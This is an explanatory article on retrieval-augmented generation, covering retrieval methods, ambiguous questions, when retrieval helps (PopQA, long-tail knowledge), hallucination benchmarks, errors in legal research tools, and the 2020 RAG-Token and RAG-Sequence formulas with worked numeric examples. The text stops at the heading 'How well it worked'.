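# Retrieval-augmented generation and its failures on ambiguous questions

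## What retrieval-augmented generation is

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique for answering questions with a language model and a searchable collection of text. For each question, a search component fetches a few short passages from the collection, which may be Wikipedia, a company's internal files or the open web. The model then writes its answer from the question and those passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) call RAG the "default way" to adapt a model to knowledge that its parameters do not hold.

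### Why a model needs outside text

A language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it and repeats. Apart from its input, the only information it can use is in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. These numbers don't change after training. A model that answers from its parameters alone works closed-book, like a student taking an exam without notes.

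Some closed-book answers are wrong because the world has changed since training ended. Others are made up. The model computes the next word in the same way whether or not its training text contained the relevant fact. When the fact was missing or rare, the most likely continuation is often still a sentence that confidently states some name or date. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a fluent statement that is false or has no support in the sources. Tang and colleagues note that even when a closed-book answer is right, the model cannot point to a passage that supports it.

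More training is one remedy, but Tang and colleagues list its drawbacks. It requires access to the model's parameters, which the makers of many commercial models do not give. Its cost grows with the amount of new material, and it can damage abilities the model already had. It is also poorly suited to material like a client's files or yesterday's news, because every change would require another round of training.

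RAG keeps such knowledge as ordinary text outside the model, where people can read it, correct it, or replace the whole collection. Lewis and colleagues tested replacement with two copies of Wikipedia, one from December 2016 and one from December 2018. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between the two dates and asked the same model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each copy, without retraining it in between. With the 2016 copy, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the copy from the other year, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders.

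But answers that depend this closely on the collection will be wrong when the collection is out of date. Even with the right copy in place, about three in ten answers in the experiment were wrong.

The model still draws on its parameters when it has passages to read. On Natural Questions, a set of real queries from Google's search engine, the 2020 system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. This helps when the remembered fact is right, but it also means that a RAG system can produce statements that the retrieved text doesn't support. Builders therefore work on grounding, which means tying the model's output to retrieved text that supports it.

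### One question through the pipeline

Take the question "Where is the Colosseum?" and a collection made from English Wikipedia.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits every article into passages, short stretches of text that the system stores and retrieves as single units. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Oche, Folashade and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems*, advise making passages long enough to carry useful context and short enough to match a narrow question. Cutting at a fixed length is fast, but it can break a text off mid-thought, and a passage may then refer to "the building" or "the capital" without identifying which one.

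Next, a neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The encoder is trained to give similar vectors to texts about similar things. The stored vectors form an index that the system can reuse for every question.

When the question comes in, an encoder turns it into a vector too. The retriever, which scores passages against the question and returns the best, compares the question's vector with a passage's vector. It commonly uses a dot product, which multiplies each number in one vector by the number in the same position in the other and adds up the results. In an invented example with only two numbers per vector, the question has the vector (0.9, 0.1), a passage on the Colosseum's location has (0.8, 0.2), and a passage on Roman cooking has (0.3, 0.9). The location passage scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 and the cooking passage 0.27 + 0.09 = 0.36,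 so the location passage ranks higher. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, and approximate search methods avoid comparing the question with all 21 million passages one at a time.

The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores, called the top-k. Software then places these passages and the question in the input of the generator, the language model that writes the answer. If one passage contains the fact that the Colosseum stands in the centre of Rome, the generator only has to repeat that fact, and the system can show the user the passage as its source.

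Dense search ranks passages by how close their vectors are to the question's vector. It can match passages that are worded differently from the question. In an example from Oche and colleagues, a query about "financial earnings" retrieves a passage about "quarterly revenue". Word-overlap search ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and its standard scoring formula is BM25. Reranking is a second pass in which a slower, more accurate model processes the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates.

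Neither kind of search is better on every task. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their dense retriever with BM25, the share of exactly correct answers from one version of their system fell from 44.0% to 31.8% on Natural Questions. On FEVER, a benchmark in which a system checks claims against Wikipedia, BM25 did slightly better, at 75.1% against 74.5%. They suspected this was because FEVER's claims focus on named people, places and things, which word overlap is good at finding. Many current systems run both searches and combine the results. A reranker may then cut the combined list to a few passages, such as three to five, for the generator to read.

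### From one search to many

Google's REALM appeared in the same year as the system of Lewis and colleagues, and both trained the retriever along with the language model. Lewis and colleagues had their generator consider each passage separately and then combined the resulting probabilities. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Cheng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) recounts that research on RAG grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. A simpler design became common, which leaves the language model unchanged and puts all the passages into its prompt with the question. Early systems of either design typically searched once per question. WebGPT, ReAct and IRCoT, three systems that *ITER* (2026) highlights, let the model search, look at the results, and search again. In the version that *Agentic-R* (2026) describes, the model first reasons about what information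 is missing and writes a search query. The retriever then adds a set of passages to those already in the model's context, and the cycle repeats until the model judges that it has enough and writes the answer. According to Tang and colleagues, the designer of a fixed pipeline settles the steps in advance, while in these newer "agentic" systems the model chooses whether to search, for what, and how often.

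Google tells website owners that its search engine's AI features rely on RAG, and that the model behind them sends out several related searches for a single question. In May 2026, Google's chief executive said that one of these features, the AI Overviews that appear with search results, had over 2.5 billion monthly users (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*).

In the survey for Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), almost half of the more than 1,000 respondents, all engineers who build AI products, said they used some form of RAG. The figure was 70% in the investment firm's 2025 edition, *Engineering and Infrastructure*. RAG use may have fallen, but part of the drop may reflect a change in terminology, since an engineer who gives a model a search tool might no longer call the result RAG. The two surveys may also have reached different kinds of respondents.

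### Recall and distractors

A generator can only read off an answer that the retriever has found. The usual measure of the retriever's success is recall: the share of questions for which at least one evidence passage, a passage that contains or supports the answer the user wants, is among those retrieved. Recall rises with k, or at worst stays level, because a longer list includes everything on the shorter one. On FEVER, Lewis and colleagues found that the top-ranked passage came from an article with the annotated evidence in 71% of cases, and that such an article was among the top ten in 90%. (These figures count articles, which flatters the retriever a little. A passage can come from the right article and still miss the sentence that matters.)

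Retrieving ten results instead of one found the right article for about 19 more questions in every hundred. It also added nine results to every question, including the 71 in a hundred where the first result had already come from the right article.

Many of those extra passages are distractors, which resemble the question but do not support the answer the user wants. For the Colosseum question, a distractor might describe gladiatorial games or a restoration of the outer wall. Oche and colleagues trace the problem to the scoring, since similarity between vectors only roughly indicates relevance. A passage on gladiators takes up part of the model's limited attention, but it proposes no other location, so a competent generator has no particular reason to answer from it.

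Some distractors, called rival passages, give a different answer under the same name. If a collection holds both an old and a new article on the government of Peru, a search for the country's president may return both, each naming a different person. The generator then has to choose, and reading more carefully will help only if something in the question or the passages (in this case, a date) shows which answer is right.

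### Ambiguous questions

Sometimes nothing in a question shows which meaning the user intends. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What is the capital of Georgia?" The answer is Atlanta if the user means the American state, and Tbilisi if the user means the country in the Caucasus. The question has two readings, or possible meanings, and their correct answers conflict.

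Lee and colleagues define a question as ambiguous if its valid answers include two that cannot both hold under a single interpretation of it. "Where is the Colosseum?" has several correct answers, but it is not ambiguous, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all true together and describe the same place. A system that only counted different answers would treat it as ambiguous and ask whether the user wanted the city or the country.

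For the Georgia question, passages about Atlanta and passages about Tbilisi both contain the words "capital" and "Georgia", so matching those words does not separate them. Dense search has no better grounds for telling them apart, because both kinds of passage are about the capital of Georgia. A reranker that reads each passage alongside the question does not help either, because both kinds answer it. For a user who means the country, every passage on Atlanta is a rival passage, and an unusually persuasive one, because it is on topic and accurate and it answers the question as worded. Cleaning up the collection would not remove it, because there is nothing wrong with it.

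Raising k can help when the first few passages all concern the American state, because a longer list is more likely to include Tbilisi. But it can also bring in more text about Atlanta, and the system can't learn which Georgia the user meant from any number of passages, because the collection doesn't contain that information. The user knows it, and an earlier turn of the conversation may include it.

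Cheng and colleagues describe real users' queries as often ambiguous or implicit. Someone planning a trip to the Caucasus has no reason to think of Atlanta when typing a question about Georgia. This ambiguity makes even recall hard to measure, because which passages count as evidence depends on what the user meant. Five retrieved passages about Atlanta would be relevant to a user asking about the state but useless to one asking about the country.

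## When retrieval helps: questions about rarely mentioned facts

The first choice in building a question-answering system is whether to retrieve at all. Searching takes time, and retrieved passages lengthen the model's input, which then takes more computation to process. Some of the passages will also be distractors. Retrieval doesn't help when the model can already answer correctly without it, so the choice depends on which questions the model can answer closed-book. Two studies from late 2022 measured this in detail.

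### Facts that training text seldom mentions

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' accuracy on a question with the number of training documents relevant to it. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", their software counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. This count is rough. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

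Accuracy closely tracked the number of relevant documents in the training text. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions with around ten relevant documents in its training text, and over 55% of those with around ten thousand. Questions at the low end are called long-tail questions because a chart of facts sorted by how often people write about them has a few tall bars followed by a long, low tail.

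Perhaps rare facts just make for harder questions. Kandpal and colleagues checked this against people, and found that human annotators who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. They also ran a more direct test. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web text, sampled 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted all the documents relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what was left. On questions that had originally had many relevant documents, the second model did much worse. On the rare ones the two models hardly differed, since the first had done badly too. (The deletions removed about 30% of the training text, so the second model also trained for fewer steps, which probably explains a small part of the drop.)

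More training text did not seem like an easy fix, because the same facts tend to be rare in all large collections. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by their number of relevant documents in each of five collections, and the rankings from any two collections had a correlation of at least 0.87. Larger models did better on rare questions, but each equal gain required multiplying the number of parameters by the same factor. Extrapolating from this trend, the researchers estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The estimate assumes that developers change only the model's size, but they have since made many other changes.

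### PopQA: popular and obscure subjects

Counting documents requires access to a model's training text, which many developers keep private. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) instead used public data on the monthly page views of the Wikipedia article about each question's subject. They used templates such as "In what city was [subject] born?" to turn facts from Wikidata, a public database, into about 14,000 questions. The dataset, PopQA, covers 16 kinds of fact and includes many subjects that few people look up.

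The strongest model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, it scored 19%, only slightly above the 15% scored by a much smaller model with 6 billion parameters. Greater size mostly improved recall of popular facts. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since a person's nationality, for example, can often be guessed from their name.

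Mallen and colleagues then gave each model one paragraph from Wikipedia, the top result of a retriever. On the 4,000 rarest questions, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and a retrieved paragraph outperformed GPT-3 without one. But on questions about popular subjects, the paragraph made little difference to GPT-3's accuracy or lowered it. The table divides all the PopQA questions by whether GPT-3 answered correctly with and without a paragraph from Contriever, a dense retriever.

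| GPT-3's answers | Share of questions | How often the paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 24% | 83% |
| Right only with retrieval | 17% | 88% |
| Right only without retrieval | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both ways | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval corrected GPT-3's answers to 17% of the questions and turned correct answers into wrong ones on another 10%, for a net gain of seven percentage points. In most of the cases where retrieval hurt, the retrieved paragraph didn't contain the answer. According to estimates from the table, about 13% of all questions were ones that GPT-3 answered correctly without retrieval but for which the retrieved paragraph lacked the answer. With that paragraph, GPT-3 got roughly two thirds of them wrong.

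### Retrieving only below a popularity threshold

These results suggest searching when the subject is obscure and answering closed-book when it is popular, a rule Mallen and colleagues called Adaptive Retrieval. For each kind of fact, they chose the page-view threshold for switching between the two that gave the highest accuracy on a separate set of questions.

A system that always picked the better of GPT-3's two answers would have scored 51% on PopQA, the sum of the first three rows in the table. The best version of the rule reached 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. For popular subjects, this version had GPT-3 write a background paragraph before answering. The rule also saved money, because GPT-3 paired with BM25, the word-overlap search, needed retrieval for only 40% of the questions.

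Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less, because they could answer so few questions without retrieval that the rule triggered a search almost every time. This may help explain why Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval raised average accuracy at every level of frequency, from rare facts to popular ones. They tested the GPT-Neo family, whose largest model has 20 billion parameters, and a model that gets fewer answers right without retrieval has fewer that a bad paragraph can turn into wrong ones. They also supplied three paragraphs instead of one, which made it more likely that at least one contained the answer.

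The rule is harder to apply outside PopQA. Every PopQA question comes with a link to its subject's Wikidata entry and a label for the kind of fact, so a program can look up the right page views and threshold. Real users' questions come with neither, so if someone asks about an obscure person who shares a famous person's name, a program might look up the famous person's page views instead and skip a search that the model needed to answer correctly.

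### What recent models know, and how often they guess

Closed-book knowledge has improved a great deal since GPT-3. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures it with *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields that include law, health and software engineering. The highest reported accuracy rose from 57% in April 2026, for GPT-5.5, to 67% by September, for Claude Fable 5.1. The firm then removed questions that had become too easy, and Claude Fable 5.1 again came first on the revised set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 68%. Even the top-scoring model therefore failed to answer about a third of the questions correctly from memory.

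It matters to a builder whether a model guesses on that third or admits that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. In autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the revised set, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

Claude Fable 5.1's other scores imply that it guessed far more often. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for refusing. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That makes its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, nearly 70% (22/32). Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. The same arithmetic puts its accuracy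 at about 59%, lower than Claude Fable 5.1's, but it answered only about 5% of the questions wrongly.

A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself, because any model could reach zero by refusing every question. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Net scores are more informative because they also reward knowledge, and these scores have clearly improved. When the benchmark launched, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

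These differences affect whether to retrieve. In an agentic system, a model that can detect gaps in its knowledge can search only when it needs to, which saves time. A model that tends to guess may answer without searching, so there is more reason to require retrieval. However, the benchmark tests only recall, and a model that guesses when it has no search tool might still use one sensibly.

### Predicting whether retrieval will help

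A system could also try to predict, question by question, whether retrieval will improve the answer. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, compared many ways of doing this. They defined the gain from retrieval as

gain = log(quality of the answer with passages ÷ quality of the answer without them),

which is positive when retrieval helps and negative when it hurts. They measured it for two models, Falcon3-10B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three sets of questions, supplying five Wikipedia passages each time. The average gain was positive, but on HotpotQA, one of the three sets, it was negative for more than 30% of the questions.

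Statistics based on the question alone, such as the rarity of its words in the collection, barely predicted the actual gain. Most had correlations with it of 0 to 0.1, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Dado and colleagues did not test the popularity of the question's subject, so their result doesn't contradict the PopQA rule, but it suggests that word rarity is a poor substitute for page views.

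Predictions improved once the system had the passages. A small model trained to read the question and passages together reached correlations of up to 0.5. Another method, Internal Prober, examines the numbers inside the language model after it processes the prompt but before it writes anything. Its correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.61. The most accurate method compared two finished answers, one written with the passages and one without, and reached 0.89 on some tests. It takes too much computation for normal use because it has to generate both answers in full.

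The next table shows how using these predictions affected answer quality. Falcon3-10B wrote the answers, BM25 retrieved the passages, and GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 1. In the "selective" column, the system used the passages only when Internal Prober predicted they would help.

| Questions | Closed-book | Always retrieve | Selective | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.380 | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.558 |
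| HotpotQA | 0.317 | 0.525 | 0.530 | 0.587 |
| TriviaQA | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.782 | 0.821 |

Most of the improvement came from retrieving at all, and selection added between 0.005 and 0.024. Selection didn't save any searches, because Internal Prober needs the passages to make its prediction.

A better retriever can help more than a good selector. On one of the study's quality measures, passages from BM25 lowered Llama's average on Natural Questions from 0.439 to 0.329. Selecting with Internal Prober raised it to 0.455, but giving Llama passages from a dense retriever every time raised it to 0.497. For models of this size, always retrieving with a good retriever is a reasonable default. Larger models answer more questions correctly without retrieval, so useless passages can spoil more of their answers, but they may also be less affected by such passages. Dado and colleagues did not test any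 larger models.

### Errors that remain after retrieval

Retrieval reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it, though some companies that sell legal research software have claimed that it does. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three such products and found that they hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions. All three hallucinated less often than closed-book GPT-4.

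The researchers wrote or collected 202 legal questions, registered them publicly before testing, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. LexisNexis's promise covers much less, because a link can lead to a real case that has nothing to do with the answer. Lexis+ AI was the most reliable product, with 65% of its answers accurate and properly sourced. For Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, the figure was 42%. It hallucinated on a third of the questions, partly because its longer answers gave it more chances to make a mistake. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a narrower collection, refused or gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. When it did give a complete answer, it was almost as likely to hallucinate as to be accurate.

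These figures describe products from spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second version soon after the test, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to cover older versions. The rates may well be lower now, but the causes are more likely to remain because they come from the way retrieval and generation work together.

One cause is that the search finds nothing relevant. A retriever returns its highest-scoring passages even when none of them is any good. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named a real case by a different judge, probably because the text used the word "judge" repeatedly and the plaintiff's name was William Luther. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, 34% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and 20% of Westlaw's.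 (An error could have several causes, so the shares for one product can add up to more than 100%.)

In other cases the tools relied on a source that was on the right subject but did not apply, such as a ruling that a higher court had since overturned. Such a source is a rival passage whose wording may not show that it is out of date. Relying on these sources contributed to 23% to 38% of hallucinations, depending on the product.

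Sometimes a model seems to answer wrongly despite having the right evidence. Ask Practical Law AI stated that courts still judge abortion restrictions by the "undue burden" standard, which the US Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. It cited three articles that all discussed the change, one of them in its title. A model may repeat an old rule because its training data contained far more text about it than about the new one. But the products show users which documents they retrieved, not the exact excerpts that reached the model, so an outsider can't tell whether the model failed to use the evidence or never received it.

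Finally, a model can misread the right passage. In a case about the online game Second Life, a court described the defendant's announcement that it would recognise players' rights to what they created. Westlaw's tool reported this as the court's own position. Reasoning errors like this one contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, even though the passages it retrieved often seemed relevant.

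Whether errors come mainly from failed retrieval or from misreading the retrieved text depends on the material. In the PopQA experiment, GPT-3 with retrieval answered 59% of the questions wrongly. Judging from the table of its answers, the retrieved paragraph lacked the answer in about 52% of all questions and contained it in only about 7% that the model still got wrong. A PopQA question asks for a single fact, which is easy to copy from the right paragraph, so a better retriever could have prevented many of the errors. Court opinions are harder to read because they report each side's arguments and earlier courts' decisions before giving their own ruling, so a model can find the right opinion and still take the wrong sentence from it.

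## Weighing passages one by one: the 2020 formulation

A system that retrieves several passages has to turn them into one answer. Most systems today put all the passages into a single prompt. Lewis and colleagues instead ran the generator separately on each passage, with the same question each time, and added up the resulting probabilities. Their equations are still useful because they give each passage an explicit weight, so readers can calculate what happens when two passages disagree.

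### From scores to weights

The 2020 system took its retriever from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020). The retriever has one encoder for questions and another for passages. Both started as copies of BERT, an earlier language model, and each turns its text into a vector of 768 numbers. A passage's score is the dot product of its vector and the question's vector.

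Karpukhin and colleagues trained the encoders on questions paired with passages that answer them. For each question they compared the right passage's score, s⁺, with the scores of wrong passages, s⁻, and adjusted both encoders to reduce

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺) ÷ (exp(s⁺) + the sum of exp(s⁻) over the wrong passages) ].

As the right passage's score rises further above the others, the fraction approaches 1 and the loss approaches 0. Most of the wrong passages required no extra search, because they were the right passages for other questions in the same training batch. For each question, the researchers also added a harder wrong passage, a high-ranking BM25 result that shared many words with the question but did not contain the annotated answer.

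On Natural Questions, the dense retriever's top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of test questions, against 59.1% for BM25. The retriever needed as few as 1,000 training questions to outperform BM25. It did worse than BM25 on only one of five datasets, SQuAD, whose annotators wrote their questions while looking at the passage and so tended to reuse its words.

This training may teach the retriever to reject passages that answer another reading of an ambiguous question. If the annotated answer to "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Atlanta, a passage about Tbilisi matches the question's words but lacks the annotated answer, so it qualifies as a hard wrong passage. Karpukhin and colleagues also removed Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the people, places and things that share a name, so the retriever had no access to the pages that most plainly show a name is ambiguous.

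Scores can be of any size, so Lewis and colleagues converted them into weights that add up to 1. If x is the question, z a passage, and q(x) and d(z) their vectors, the weight of the passage is

p(z | x) = exp(d(z) · q(x)) ÷ Σ<sub>z′</sub> exp(d(z′) · q(x)).

The two scores in the Colosseum example, 0.74 and 0.36, would become weights of 0.59 and 0.41. Because of the exponential, a passage that scores 3 points higher than another gets about 20 times the weight.

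### Two ways to add up the passages

The generator supplies p(y | x, z), the probability of an answer y given the question and one passage. The training data doesn't record which passage an answer came from, so Lewis and colleagues treated the passage as a hidden variable, a quantity that affects the outcome but that nobody observes. The usual way to handle a hidden variable is to consider every value it could take and add up the results, each weighted by its probability:

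p(y | x) = Σ<sub>z</sub> p(z | x) · p(y | x, z).

This step is called marginalisation. In principle the sum covers all 21 million passages, but Lewis and colleagues include only the top k. In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) use the same shortcut and note that it is reasonable if most passages have weights close to zero.

A generator writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub> and so on. Putting that product into the sum gives the first of the two models, RAG-Sequence:

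p(y | x) ≈ Σ<sub>z in top-k</sub> p(z | x) · Π<sub>i</sub> p(y<sub>i</sub> | x, z, y<sub>1</sub>…y<sub>i−1</sub>).

Each term in this sum asks a single passage to account for the entire answer. The other model, RAG-Token, does the summing inside the product:

p(y | x) ≈ Π<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>z in top-k</sub> p(z | x) · p(y<sub>i</sub> | x, z, y<sub>1</sub>…y<sub>i−1</sub>).

RAG-Token mixes the passages separately for each token, so different parts of an answer can come from different passages. When the answer is a single token, as with the true-or-false labels in FEVER, its formula is identical to RAG-Sequence's.

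### Two people with one name

Suppose a user asks when and where Peter Holt was born, and the collection covers two people of that name. One was born in Leeds in 1946 and the other in York in 1952. The retriever returns three passages. (The people and all the numbers are invented.)

| Passage | Weight | Year given | City given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1946 | Leeds |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1952 | York |
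| 3 | 0.25 | none | York |

To simplify the arithmetic, we treat the year and the city as one token each and assume that the generator gives probability 1 to whatever the passage states. Passage 3 doesn't state a year, so we assume that the generator gives 0.1 to 1946, 0.1 to 1952, and spreads the remaining 0.8 thinly over other years.

RAG-Token starts with the year. The probability of 1946 is 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.425, and the probability of 1952 is 0.35 + 0.025 = 0.375. For the city, it uses the original weights again, which give Leeds 0.40 and York 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. RAG-Sequence instead scores each complete answer passage by passage and then adds the results.

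| Answer | RAG-Token | RAG-Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1946, Leeds | 0.425 × 0.40 = 0.170 | 0.40 |
| 1946, York | 0.425 × 0.60 = 0.255 | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 |
| 1952, York | 0.375 × 0.60 = 0.225 | 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.375 |
| 1952, Leeds | 0.375 × 0.40 = 0.150 | 0 |

RAG-Token's most probable answer is "1946, York", which is true of neither man. Each half is the best-supported choice on its own, but no passage supports the combination.

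RAG-Sequence nearly rules that answer out. Its top answer is "1946, Leeds", which is at least true of one of the two. But the margin is only 0.40 to 0.375, and moving 0.015 of weight from passage 1 to passage 2 would reverse the order. The user sees only one date and one city, with no sign that another answer scored almost as high.

A real generator's input also includes the words written so far, so after "1946" a run on passage 2 might give York a lower probability, since that passage is about someone born in 1952. In this example, "1946, York" remains the most probable answer only if that run still gives York a probability above about 0.8. The calculation therefore shows how RAG-Token can go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does.

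Models that write several tokens at once face a related problem. *Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that the parts of a name have to match, so the model should write "Albert Einstein" or "Isaac Newton", not "Albert Newton". Strong evidence reduces the risk of a mismatch because the model can copy the whole name from the passage. This probably helps less with Peter Holt, since there are two strong passages to copy from.

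### Updating the weights

The difference between the two formulas comes down to what happens to the weights as the answer grows. RAG-Token uses the original p(z | x) at every token. RAG-Sequence is equivalent to a token-by-token procedure that keeps revising them by Bayes' rule:

new weight of z ∝ p(z | x) × the probability that z gave to the tokens written so far.

In *BERAG*, Chen, Mei and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built on this rule. In the example, the rule cuts passage 2's weight to zero once the system has written "1946". Passage 1's weight rises to 0.40 ÷ 0.425 = 0.94, and passage 3's falls to 0.06. Leeds now has probability 0.94, and 0.425 × 0.94 gives 0.40, the RAG-Sequence figure.

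Leaving the weights unchanged is useful because some answers need material from more than one passage. Lewis and colleagues had their models write clues in the style of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which often combine two facts about their subject. For Hemingway, one retrieved passage mentioned *A Farewell to Arms* and another *The Sun Also Rises*, and RAG-Token wrote a clue that named both. The passage that best explained the output changed from one title to the next. On this task, RAG-Token scored 22.6 and RAG-Sequence 21.5 on a measure of word overlap that gives extra weight to matching names.

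The two passages in that case were about the same Hemingway, but RAG-Token has no step that checks whether passages are about the same person. It can therefore combine one man's birth year with another man's birthplace in the same way that it combines two novels by one writer.

### Training without labelled passages

Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the generator together on pairs of questions and answers, adjusting both to reduce −log p(y | x) for the annotated answer y. They did not label which passages were useful, but the retriever can still learn because its weights appear in the formula for p(y | x).

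Guu and colleagues worked out what a training step does to the score of each passage. It pushes the score in proportion to

r(z) = [ p(y | x, z) ÷ p(y | x) − 1 ] × p(z | x).

Since p(y | x) is the weighted average over all the passages, a passage's score goes up if it predicts the annotated answer better than average, and down if it does worse. The same formula holds for RAG-Sequence.

If the annotated answer to the Holt question is again "1946, Leeds", the average is 0.40. The push on passage 1 is (1 ÷ 0.40 − 1) × 0.40 = +0.60, while passages 2 and 3 get −0.35 and −0.25. These pushes would be desirable if there were only one Peter Holt. Because there are two, passage 2 gets the largest downward push even though it is accurate and complete, only because the annotator had the other man in mind.

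This indirect training can greatly improve retrieval. Glass, Rossiello and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Robust Retrieval Augmented Generation for Zero-shot Slot Filling*. In slot filling, the system receives an entity and a relation, such as a person and "place of birth", and has to supply the missing value. They started with a dense retriever trained on Natural Questions and trained it further using only the generator's answers, leaving the passage encoder unchanged. Recall in the top five rose from 30% to 66% on the T-REx dataset and from 61% to 79% on zsRE.

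But the method needs a reasonable retriever to start with. Guu and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which early passages are irrelevant, the generator learns to ignore them, and the retriever gets no useful signal to improve from. They avoided it by first training the retriever to match sentences to the documents they came from. Lewis and colleagues instead started from the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, already trained on labelled passages. Even so, when Lewis and colleagues tried the method on story writing, the retriever sometimes "collapsed" and returned the same passages for every input.

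Joint training is not always better than training the parts separately. Karpukhin and colleagues tried both with their own question-answering system, and joint training scored lower on Natural Questions, at 39.8% against 41.5%.

Cutting the sum off at k passages also means that a useful passage just below the cut-off contributes nothing to the training signal. In *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) list truncated sums among the methods whose training signals are biased or too noisy. They report better results on five datasets with a different training algorithm.

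### Why the index stayed fixed

Changing the passage encoder makes every stored vector out of date. Karpukhin and colleagues needed 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors to compute the vectors for 21 million passages, and another 8.5 hours on one server to build the index. A BM25 index took about 30 minutes to build. Guu and colleagues nevertheless rebuilt their index in the background every several hundred steps during their main training stage.

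Lewis and colleagues kept the passage encoder and the index fixed during training and found that their system still performed well. Because the passage vectors are fixed, training can move a question's vector towards more useful passages but can't move two passages apart. The gap between the scores of passages z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> is (d(z<sub>1</sub>) − d(z<sub>2</sub>)) · q(x), so if the passages on the two Holts have nearly the same vector, only a very large question vector could give them clearly different scores.

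A fixed passage encoder also makes the collection easy to replace. Anyone can encode new text and build a new index without further training, as Lewis and colleagues did when they swapped one year's Wikipedia for another's in their test on world leaders.

### Finding the most probable answer

The formulas give the probability of any proposed answer, but a system also has to find a good one. The simplest method, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps several promising partial answers and extends them all. Both work directly with RAG-Token because it produces one combined set of probabilities at each step.

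For RAG-Sequence, Lewis and colleagues searched for candidate answers separately with each passage, then pooled them. "Thorough decoding" computes the probability of every candidate under every passage, including passages whose own search did not produce it. "Fast decoding" counts those missing probabilities as zero. In the Holt example, if the search on passage 3 did not produce "1952, York", fast decoding would score that answer at 0.35, while thorough decoding would add the missing 0.025. Lewis and colleagues used thorough decoding for question answering, where answers are short, and fast decoding for longer texts.

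The updating rule in *BERAG* allows a single search instead, but with greedy decoding, word order can determine which man the reply describes when two answers are close in probability. If the system writes the year first, it picks 1946 (0.425) and then Leeds. If it writes the city first, it picks York (0.60) and then, with the updated weights, 1952, even though "Leeds, 1946" has the higher overall probability.

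### How well it worked

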